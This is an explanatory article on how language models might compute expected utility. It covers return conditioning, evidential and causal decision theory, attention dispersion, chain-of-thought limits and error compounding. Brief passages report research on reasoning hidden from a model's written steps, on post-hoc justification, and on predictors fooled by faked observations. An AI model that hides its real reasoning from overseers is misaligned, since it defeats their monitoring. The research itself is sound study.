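Russo describes a way to define success that keeps payoffs in proportion. The developer rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then labels each record a success with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. A plan's chance of being labelled a success is then its rescaled expected utility. This removes the bias towards luck but not the bias towards common plans. With payoffs divided by 100, the sure option gets 0.10 and the gamble 0.05, so conditioning on success favours the sure option by two to one if both are equally common. For the firm, the rescaled figures are 0.700 for A,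 0.693 for B and 0.727 for C. Greedy decoding now picks C, but it would pick A if A were 4% more common than C in the records. Sampling picks C only 34% of the time.

Language models add another difficulty, because a prompt can condition only on what someone might observe and write down. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. A system that predicts camera images cannot distinguish this from a safe diamond. Similarly, a prompt that says a plan succeeded selects plans that people report as successes, which may be good plans or plans whose failures nobody publishes. Their paper proposes careful conditioning to get useful work from predictors, and warns against using them directly to choose actions.

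### Return-conditioned models

Researchers have tested conditioning on success extensively in games and simulated robot control, where the total reward over an attempt is called the return. The best-known model is the Decision Transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021. *ACT* (2023) explains the procedure. For each step of each recorded attempt, the developers add up the rewards from that step to the end. They train a GPT-2 network, an early language model design, on sequences of these totals, the situations and the actions. To use the model, someone sets a target return, and the model predicts an action. The system carries out the action and lowers the target by the reward received, and the model predicts the next action.

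The original paper claimed that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions". But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the data include expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. These assumptions are stronger than those needed by dynamic programming, the classical method of working out values backwards from later steps.

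*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with chance in a small example. The data contain three actions in equal numbers. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the third action never returns exactly 1. Two thirds of the attempts that returned 1 took the safe action, and one third took the gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies those proportions, however much data it is trained on, so it averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, when always taking the safe action would return 1.

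This is compatible with Russo's proof. The chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 50% in the data to 83% under the conditioned policy, as the proof requires. The average is poor because the condition does not distinguish heavy losses from small ones.

Paster and colleagues also proved that a return-conditioned model can reach a goal consistently only if learning that the goal was reached would not change one's predictions about the environment's chance events. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded attempts so that knowing an attempt's group gives no information about its luck, then conditions on the group's average return. They compared it with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score in each task is 1.

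| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER did well because it conditions on an average return. Expected utility requires this averaging, and ordinary return conditioning leaves it out. Estimating values didn't guarantee success, since CQL, which estimates them, did worst at Connect Four.

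More recent work has extended the method, but its users must still account for luck. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses another weakness, which is that a standard return-conditioned model cannot combine the good parts of different attempts. In the paper's example, three recorded attempts have total returns of 80, 81 and 75. A standard model can at best repeat the 81, although a mixture of actions from different attempts would earn more. The paper's method has the model aim, at each step, for the best return reachable from there according to the data. This target alone would not solve the problem with gambles, because the best recorded return in the earlier gamble example is still 100. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the choice of target return among the limitations of Decision Transformers,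 and notes that they provide no hard safety guarantees.

Russo describes conditioning on success as a cautious way to improve an existing policy, which explains why it remains useful even though it does not find the best policy. High targets can help, up to a point. In one of Russo's simulated problems, 99 options had volatile payoffs averaging 0.5 and one had steady payoffs averaging 0.9. Conditioning on moderately high payoffs found the steady option faster than the proportional labels did, but very high targets selected volatile options and worsened performance.

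Developers now also use the technique to post-train language models, by keeping a model's successful responses and training it to imitate them. Writing text involves no environmental chance, because each new token is just added to the text, but the score can still depend on luck. If a developer rewards the firm's model only when tomorrow's delivery earns at least 90, training will favour Plan A, whereas rewarding the plan with the highest expected utility would favour Plan C.

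### Predicting the utility of each plan

The alternative, mentioned earlier, is a system that uses a model to predict the utility of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction. The forum post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* treats the Decision Transformer as a shortcut that is faster but performs somewhat worse.

This design avoids both failures described above if its predictions are accurate. It would predict a success rate of 0.5 for the usual plan and 0.9 for the rare one, and choose the rare one. It would predict an average payoff of 10 for the sure option and 5 for the gamble, and choose the sure option. The design no longer favours a plan because people choose it often, but its predictions about rare plans may be less accurate because there are fewer records to learn from.

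Someone still has to choose the system's decision rule, such as comparing average outcomes instead of worst outcomes. The definition of "the utility of a plan" also matters, because records of an action can contain information about the circumstances in which people took it.

Suppose the firm's past dispatchers could see the mountain road, and chose A whenever it was open and B whenever it was closed. In their records, A always earned 100, B always earned 40, and nobody chose C. A predictor trained on these records would correctly predict 100 whenever a dispatcher chose A. If the firm uses that figure on a morning when nobody can see the road, it will choose A, whose expected utility is only 55.

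A reader suggests a correction for this problem in a comment under the same post. For an action a and a state of the world s, the records contain P(s | a), the probability of the state given that an expert chose the action. The firm should use P(s) instead, since its own choice is not evidence about the road. This restores the expected utilities of 55, 54 and 59. But the firm also needs to know what A yields on a closed road, and it must get this from elsewhere because the dispatchers' records contain no such case.

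There are two general ways to write the expected utility of an action:

Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The evidential rule uses the probability of each state given that one takes the action. In the causal rule, do(a) means that the action is set from outside, so only its effects count. The post says that taking the action with the highest predicted utility implements the evidential rule, and that a different kind of training, which treats actions as interventions, could produce the causal one. The commenter replies that the work the post cites assumes the causal relationships are already known, so it does not explain how a system would learn them.

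Applied properly, both rules recommend the same action in cases like the dispatchers', so these cases do not show that the evidential rule is wrong. If an evidential decision-maker takes into account that it has not seen the road, its choice is no evidence about the road. The comment makes the same point about someone who avoids the doctor because people who visit doctors are more often ill.

### Newcomb's problem

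The rules recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states with the usual amounts. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone who predicts such choices very accurately has already predicted this one, and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if they predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

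If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, the evidential calculation is:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The causal rule instead recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. The evidential rule recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

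Both calculations are correct, and philosophers have disagreed for decades about which one a rational person should follow. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many of them for holding strong opinions about the best theory for this problem without specifying a measure of performance. Even a language model that could predict exactly how much money people leave with after each choice would still need a rule for using those predictions to choose.

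Another difficulty, known as the five-and-ten problem, is that predictions about actions nobody takes are never tested. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its model correctly predicts that taking the five yields $5, but falsely predicts that taking the ten yields nothing. The agent therefore takes the five and receives $5, as predicted. However often it repeats this choice, it gets no evidence against the false prediction, because it never takes the ten.

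The usual remedy is to have the agent sometimes act at random while it learns, so that it eventually takes the ten and corrects the prediction. According to the comment, this works in ordinary problems but tends to push agents towards causal choices in problems like Newcomb's. This is probably because nobody can predict a random draw. When the agent chooses at random, the opaque box is full equally often whichever option it draws, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average.

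A language model has learned from text by many people, including some who took the ten, so it is unlikely to make this mistake. The risk is greater for a system that learns mostly from its own choices, or for a plan that nobody has tried.

### What language models choose

In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which a choice is evidence about something it does not cause. Some questions test competence by asking what a given theory recommends, and these have correct answers. Others ask about attitudes, including what the model itself would do, and decision theorists disagree about the answers. A model that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may have applied causal decision theory perfectly, so that choice alone does not show that the model is unreliable.

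In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) credit Oesterheld's group with first finding that more capable models lean more towards evidential decision theory. They report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation does not show that the theory is correct. It also does not show that capability causes the preference, since developers may train their stronger models on different text.

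The attitude score is also a rough measure. Emery Cooper, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Sixteen of them also involved other considerations. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as a "causal" answer, but a model could say no without preferring causal decision theory. On 13 of the other 17 questions, Cooper thought that evidential decision theory agreed with functional decision theory, a rival that treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running. A preference for functional decision theory therefore could not explain most of those 17 disagreements.

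Kundu and colleagues tested choices more directly with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. A causal decision-maker defects at every level of similarity, while an evidential one may cooperate with a similar player because its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

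Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at the highest levels, which neither rule readily explains.

Even models that reason evidentially need further assumptions. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed it would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If s is the similarity, cooperating is worth 3s under either assumption. Under the more common assumption, defecting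 is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s exceeds one third. Under the other, defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s exceeds five sevenths.

These assumptions are beliefs about the other player, so two models with different assumptions can disagree without either making a deductive error. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt said how different the players were instead of how similar, although "80% similar" and "20% different" should mean the same thing.

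## How a language model could compute the best option

Choosing among the delivery firm's three plans takes eleven operations. Each plan needs two multiplications and one addition, and two comparisons then find the largest of the three totals. For m plans with k possible outcomes each, the calculation takes mk multiplications, m(k − 1) additions and m − 1 comparisons, for a total of 2mk − 1 operations. A language model must also report the best plan by giving its name a high token probability.

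The firm's six multiplications do not depend on one another, and neither do its three additions, so a machine with enough parallel parts could finish in four rounds: one for the multiplications, one for the additions and two for the comparisons. A forward pass does many calculations in parallel but has a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps is harder for it than many independent ones.

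Some recent models usually get the smallest version of the problem right, a choice between a gamble and a sure option. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value, and in 2.6% of trials where it had the lower. These scores don't show how the model made its choices, or whether the same method would work on larger problems.

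### Attention as a way of selecting the maximum

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each token's representation separately, and attention layers move information between tokens. Comparing plans requires information from several places in the text, so the model has to use attention to do it.

An attention layer contains several heads. For the token it is working on, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a key and a value for every token it can see. (A "value" here is just another list of numbers and has nothing to do with utility.) Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

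weight of token i = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j)

The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose earlier layers have computed the firm's three expected utilities, and an attention head uses them as scores for the names of the plans. With scores of 55 for Plan A, 54 for Plan B and 59 for Plan C, Plan C gets a weight of 0.976, so the output is almost entirely C. But if the network stores the same totals on a smaller scale, as 5.5, 5.4 and 5.9, the weights are 0.29 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.44 for C. The output is then a blend of all three plans, and a later layer has to separate C from the others.

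The range of the scores therefore limits how cleanly a head can select one item. Let the highest score be M, and let no other score be more than D below it. The top item does best when all the other n − 1 items have the lowest possible score, M − D. Its weight is then:

exp(M) / [exp(M) + (n − 1) × exp(M − D)] = 1 / [1 + (n − 1) × exp(−D)]

No other arrangement gives it more weight. With D = 5, the maximum weight is about 0.99 for three items, 0.94 for 10, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000.

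*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that this spreading-out, called dispersion, eventually affects every softmax head that attends to the whole text. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, which together keep the scores within fixed limits however long the text is. The paper also measured D in two small open models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. D averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8, and 5.8 across the heads of Gemma 7B, with a maximum of 32.7.

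They tested the effect on a task by training a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items, then tested it on larger sets, with and without a correction called adaptive temperature. Temperature is the number that divides the scores before softmax, so lowering it concentrates the weights on the highest scores. Adaptive temperature lowers it when the weights are too spread out.

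| Items in the set | Accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Adaptive temperature helped only a little here. Even a temperature of zero, which gives all the weight to the item with the highest score, would sometimes have picked the wrong item on long lists. Adaptive temperature helped Gemma 2B more when the researchers also used it while training the model on thirty textbook algorithms, improving performance on nearly all of them. They still call it an ad hoc fix and recommend work on architectures that depend less on softmax.

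Later researchers have followed that advice. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. The weights can then stay concentrated in a very long text if only a few tokens get any weight. Another approach picks a fixed number of tokens, then applies softmax only to those. *DashAttention* (2026) confirms that the weights do not disperse in the second step, but finds that dispersion can return in the first step when several heads share one selection and the system combines their scores with softmax.

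### Why the bound does not cover the whole network

A model may choose the best of 1,000 plans more than 13% of the time even if the maximum weight is 0.13, because that is 148 times the weight of any other plan and later layers can amplify the difference. A wider range of scores also raises the maximum weight. A head can give the best of 1,000 items a weight of 0.9 if D is at least 9.1, and a head as wide as the widest in Gemma 2B could give it more than 0.999. Some transformers also have heads that attend only to nearby text. These could pick the best plan in each group of ten, and later layers could compare the winners, so choosing among 1,000 plans would take three rounds.

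However, a head assigns weights to tokens rather than to plans. If the description of the firm's three plans takes up 200 tokens and D is 5, the maximum weight for one token is 0.43, not 0.99. Long prompts can therefore make selection harder even when there are few options.

Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion makes a whole transformer get some inputs wrong once the inputs are long enough. However, the required length may be far beyond any realistic list of plans, and the proof covers only a single forward pass.

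In practice, comparing totals seems easier for language models than calculating them. Almost all the models tested in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) were perfect at sorting numbers and finding the smallest and largest. Models that answered with little or no written reasoning were also excellent at addition and averages, but did very badly at multiplication and division. Written reasoning improved the results, but took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for one calculation. If a firm's probabilities and payoffs are hard to multiply, a model would be more likely to get a total wrong than to pick the wrong option from a list of correct totals.

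Computations that need many steps in sequence are another obstacle. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models that had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B correctly answered about 91% of four-digit multiplications when given ten worked examples, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations. In a nested problem, each operation needs the result of the one before it, so the model can't do them in parallel.

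The known impossibility results do not rule out a transformer computing expected utility. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. Finding the option with the highest expected utility requires multiplying pairs of numbers, adding up lists and finding a maximum, all of which are in TC⁰.

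Models may still fail to do what the theory allows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked for the sum of the numbers for a list of words. Without writing out steps, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words. A parallel machine could look up all the numbers at once and add them in a few rounds, so the limit probably comes from what the models learned.

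### What written steps add

Each forward pass can read what the model has already written, so the number of sequential steps in a calculation can grow with the length of the text instead of being limited by the number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for a problem stated in n tokens.

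| Number of written steps | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems solvable with a very small, logarithmic amount of memory |
| In proportion to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, and each token it writes records one step of the machine. To read a position on the machine's tape, the transformer searches back through its own text for the step where the machine last wrote to that position.

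The positive half of the result assumes idealised attention, which can put zero weight on everything except the relevant item. Softmax cannot do this exactly, as the bound on selection shows. The proof also assumes a small change to the usual design and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The claim that writing out steps adds computational power relies on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

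*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached similar conclusions for networks with a fixed number of layers and limited precision. One of its examples is equivalent to tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles, a problem that most experts believe lies outside TC⁰. A network can solve it by writing out a number of steps proportional to the number of shuffles. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as showing that, without these steps, such problems would need more layers as the input grew.

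Solving the firm's table doesn't require this extra power in principle, and a written solution takes only 2mk − 1 operations, roughly proportional to the table's size. But these theorems concern what the network could do with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, varying the share of solutions that included every intermediate calculation rather than only the answer. When all the solutions included the steps, the models quickly learned to multiply. When only 10% or 25% did, accuracy under greedy decoding was close to zero after next-token training and rose to 100% after reinforcement learning.

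In some runs, the models had already learned the procedure before reinforcement learning began. Sampling at temperature 1 produced a mixture of short guesses, which were nearly always wrong, and long solutions, which were right. Greedy decoding produced short answers because they were more common in the training text, just as a model may choose the usual plan over the best one. Reinforcement learning made the long solutions more likely than the short answers.

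### Errors over a long calculation

Suppose a firm has five plans with four possible outcomes each, and calculating which plan is best takes 39 operations. If each operation has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the whole calculation has a 0.99³⁹, or 68%, chance of being correct. If each operation has a 99.9% chance, the whole calculation has a 96% chance.

Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made a similar argument about tokens in 2023. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual example, in which an error rate of 1% per token leaves a 100-token answer with a 37% chance of being correct. It counters that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, while grammar and context make most of the others nearly certain. If the five-plan solution takes 400 tokens and errors occur only at its 39 results, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the solution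 has a 68% chance of being correct. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be 2%.

A wrong step also does not always lead to a wrong choice. If the model in the three-plan example miscalculates A's total as 58 instead of 55, it still chooses C. It chooses wrongly only if it puts A or B above C. An error in one product changes only one plan's total. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that errors generally spread less when each part of a text depends on only a few nearby parts, and gives code as an example.

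Some errors look independent. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Every model working without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some errors even at 20 digits. In many of the mistakes, the model wrongly carried a one, or failed to carry it, where two digits added up to 9 or 10. If there are n such places and the model has an independent chance p of a mistake at each, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula fitted the results well.

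Other mistakes followed a pattern. Models sometimes misaligned the two numbers, which made every later digit wrong. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each.

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested models on arithmetic with clinical information that took one, two or three steps. The last column below cubes the one-step accuracy to give the three-step accuracy expected if errors were independent. The measured three-step accuracy was higher than this in some cases and lower in others.

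| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Three steps if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 | 95.5% | 84.5% | 68.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 88.5% |

The comparison is rough because a one-step question also tests whether the model reads the right number from the record, which it may not have to do again at each step. Even so, Qwen3 without reasoning did far worse than it would have if its errors at each step were independent, and with reasoning it did somewhat better.

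One reason for the worse results is that mistakes can cause further mistakes. In another version of their word-sum task, Sinha and colleagues gave models one new word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, more than half its runs contained an error. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at later additions, even though a wrong previous total did not count against them when those additions were scored. Larger models did better with long records, but errors in the records still made them less accurate.

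One might expect this from text prediction, since a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. The training may have reduced their tendency to continue a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the record, as the system did, may have helped.

If errors make further errors more likely, accuracy should fall slowly at first and then sharply as a calculation gets longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models repeated a simple operation many times. Their accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. This pattern favors choices among a few plans, because the calculation may end well before the sharp drop.

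Models that reason in writing can now carry out much longer calculations than the firm needs. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be about 99.99% accurate per word and would get 39 such steps all right 99.6% of the time. On the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro would do so 93% of the time. The test used additions of two-digit numbers and models from 2025, so accuracy could be lower for awkward multiplications and higher for newer models.

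Accuracy still declines steeply in tests on a wider range of models. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy was about 43% lower on 95-step arithmetic procedures than on 5-step ones. Models almost never gave a correct answer after first giving a wrong one.

### Checking and correcting

Repeating each step can make a calculation far more reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a voting rule that asks for the same step again and again until one answer is k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the chance that the right one wins is:

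1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. The 39-operation calculation would then be right 99.996% of the time, compared with 68% without voting.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes over a million moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, received the strategy and the current position and had to give one move. A program counted the votes, and the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

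Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of pieces must swap places along a line, and the models again had the strategy in the prompt. Most moves were almost always right, but in the longer versions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time at a few positions, so adding votes there doesn't correct the mistake.

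The proposed remedy is to have the model predict several moves ahead whenever its first answers disagree. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. The system also combines predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini finished versions with 195 moves, but when it took each move in isolation, it failed beyond 143. Different models mostly made mistakes at different positions, so asking several models might also help.

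When choosing among plans, a model could similarly check each total by calculating it in a second way or in a different order. Repeating the same multiplication would be less useful if the model consistently gets it wrong.

### Whether the written steps decide the answer

If a model writes totals of 55, 54 and 59 for Plans A, B and C and then names C, the totals may have determined its choice. But the choice may also have been fixed before the model wrote anything, with the calculation serving only as a justification. Someone could test this by changing 59 to 49 in the model's text and letting it continue. A model that relies on the written totals should now name A.

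*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on word problems. Removing steps did not change the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and barely changed that of DeepSeek V3.2. When the researchers inserted an arithmetic error, some models carried it through to a wrong answer, while others corrected it. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash corrected the error by writing that $7 less than $40 is $33, then reached the right answer. Another model seems to have changed its approach without mentioning the error.

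An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model ignored the written steps, or that it read them and corrected the error. Clearer evidence that written steps can affect the result comes from the models that followed the error, and from the word-sum experiment, where editing earlier totals changed the accuracy of later ones in models without extended reasoning.

Models can also do useful computation that doesn't appear in their text. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models filler tokens, such as a fixed list of animal names, before asking for an immediate answer. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition on its answers without becoming less accurate at the main task. However, the extra tokens may not always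 help by providing room for calculation, because in one test on Qwen3-235B an improvement remained even when the filler tokens had no access to the question.

Their review of earlier work describes cases in which models justified an answer they had already reached, and one study in which researchers could read the final answer from the network's internal activity well before it was apparent in the text. It also gives the main counterargument, that models often have to write down their steps to solve difficult problems. The results on word sums support this, since DeepSeek's model managed at most six words without written steps and over 100 with them. A correct answer to a problem with 39 operations probably depends on the written work, but a model might choose among the firm's three plans without it.

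### Traces of value inside the network

Researchers have also looked for values in a model's internal activity. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers fitted to predict some quantity. *Utility Engineering* (2025) first estimated each outcome's utility from a model's choices between pairs of outcomes, then trained probes to predict those utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted the choices almost as well as the estimated utilities did.

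A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicted which of two tasks they would choose. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the choices, which is evidence that a representation of preference takes part in the decision.

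*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) studies a different kind of value, the chance that the model will solve a problem correctly. Less than 1% of the internal numbers in a layer were enough to predict this chance. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer of a small Qwen model reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while doing the same to randomly chosen numbers had almost no effect. Recall of facts barely changed. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the numbers they set to zero may matter for other reasons, such as being unusually large.

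These studies concern what a model prefers or expects, which differs from an expected utility calculated from stated numbers. Research on how models do arithmetic is closer to that calculation. Bie and colleagues describe earlier research, mainly on Llama models, in which a single problem activated several separate, flawed mechanisms that together favoured the right answer. Such mechanisms could often produce 59 for Plan C without following the textbook method, and their errors would be hard to predict. To show that a network compares expected utilities, researchers would have to find its internal representations of 55, 54 and 59, lower the last one to 49, and see the answer change from C to A.

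## Tests in which the payoffs are stated

A tester can check the deduction directly by asking a model for a probability, stating the payoffs, and seeing whether the model's action follows from the probability it gave. The tester doesn't need to know the true probability.

### From two costs to a threshold

In a choice between acting and holding, the right action depends on whether the belief p reaches the threshold introduced earlier. If c_FP is the cost of a false positive (acting when the event does not happen) and c_FN is the cost of a false negative (holding when it does), the threshold is:

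p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the expected cost of one action from that of the other gives the price of choosing wrongly:

expected loss = (c_FP + c_FN) × |p − p*|

In the student-support case, an adviser reads about a 27-year-old who has no scholarship and passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is the better choice when the probability of dropout is above about 0.091. If the adviser puts that probability at 0.2, support has an expected cost of 80 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, a difference of 120. At 0.08, doing nothing is better, but only by 12.

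If the probability that the student will leave is 0.2, the student will probably stay, but the adviser should still offer support. An adviser who acted only on the more likely outcome would wrongly withhold it.

### Two kinds of error

This case comes from an October 2026 study of small models by Yamin and colleagues. The study used 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. The researchers turned ten records from each dataset into short prose descriptions, making 200 cases. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, whose thresholds ran from 0.091 to 0.909, and with eight framings. They asked each combination twice, for a total of 16,000 decision prompts.

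The table shows the eight framings with the student's costs. The threshold is 1/11 in every row, but no prompt states it.

| Framing | What the prompt offers |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 1,100 |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover that pays 1,100 |
| Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 |
| Trading | Buy a contract for 100 that earns a profit of 1,000 or expires worthless |
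| Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Holdout | Sell now for 100, or wait for 1,100 that comes only if the event happens |
| Loss ratio | A miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm |
| Utility ratio | Acting correctly earns 10 times as much as holding correctly |

The researchers first showed a model the evidence alone, asked for the probability five times, and averaged the answers. In a fresh conversation they showed the same evidence with a decision problem, and the model gave a probability and an action together. They could then measure two errors:

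- belief distortion, the average distance between the first probability and the one the model gives when it decides;
- decision error, the share of actions that contradict the probability in the same response.

Suppose a model first gives the student a 0.3 chance of dropping out. If it later gives 0.05 and recommends no support, its estimate has fallen by 0.25, but its recommendation fits the new estimate. If it gives 0.3 again and recommends no support, its estimate is stable, but it has deduced the wrong action.

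Sampling makes stated probabilities vary even when nothing has distorted them. Yamin and colleagues therefore estimated how large the average distance would be from randomness alone:

noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of probabilities stated with a decision, and σ_A is the spread of those stated from the evidence alone. The formula divides by five because the researchers averaged five answers. If both spreads were 0.1, the floor would be about 0.087. The researchers removed the floor by subtracting its square from the square of the measured distance and taking the square root, so a measured distance of 0.20 would leave an excess of 0.18.

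The tests covered six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. When each model had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of its decisions contradicted the belief it gave in the same response, and the larger models did hardly any better. Beliefs also shifted when payoffs appeared, by an excess of 0.16 to 0.24. A shift of that size can move a belief from well above the 0.091 threshold to below it.

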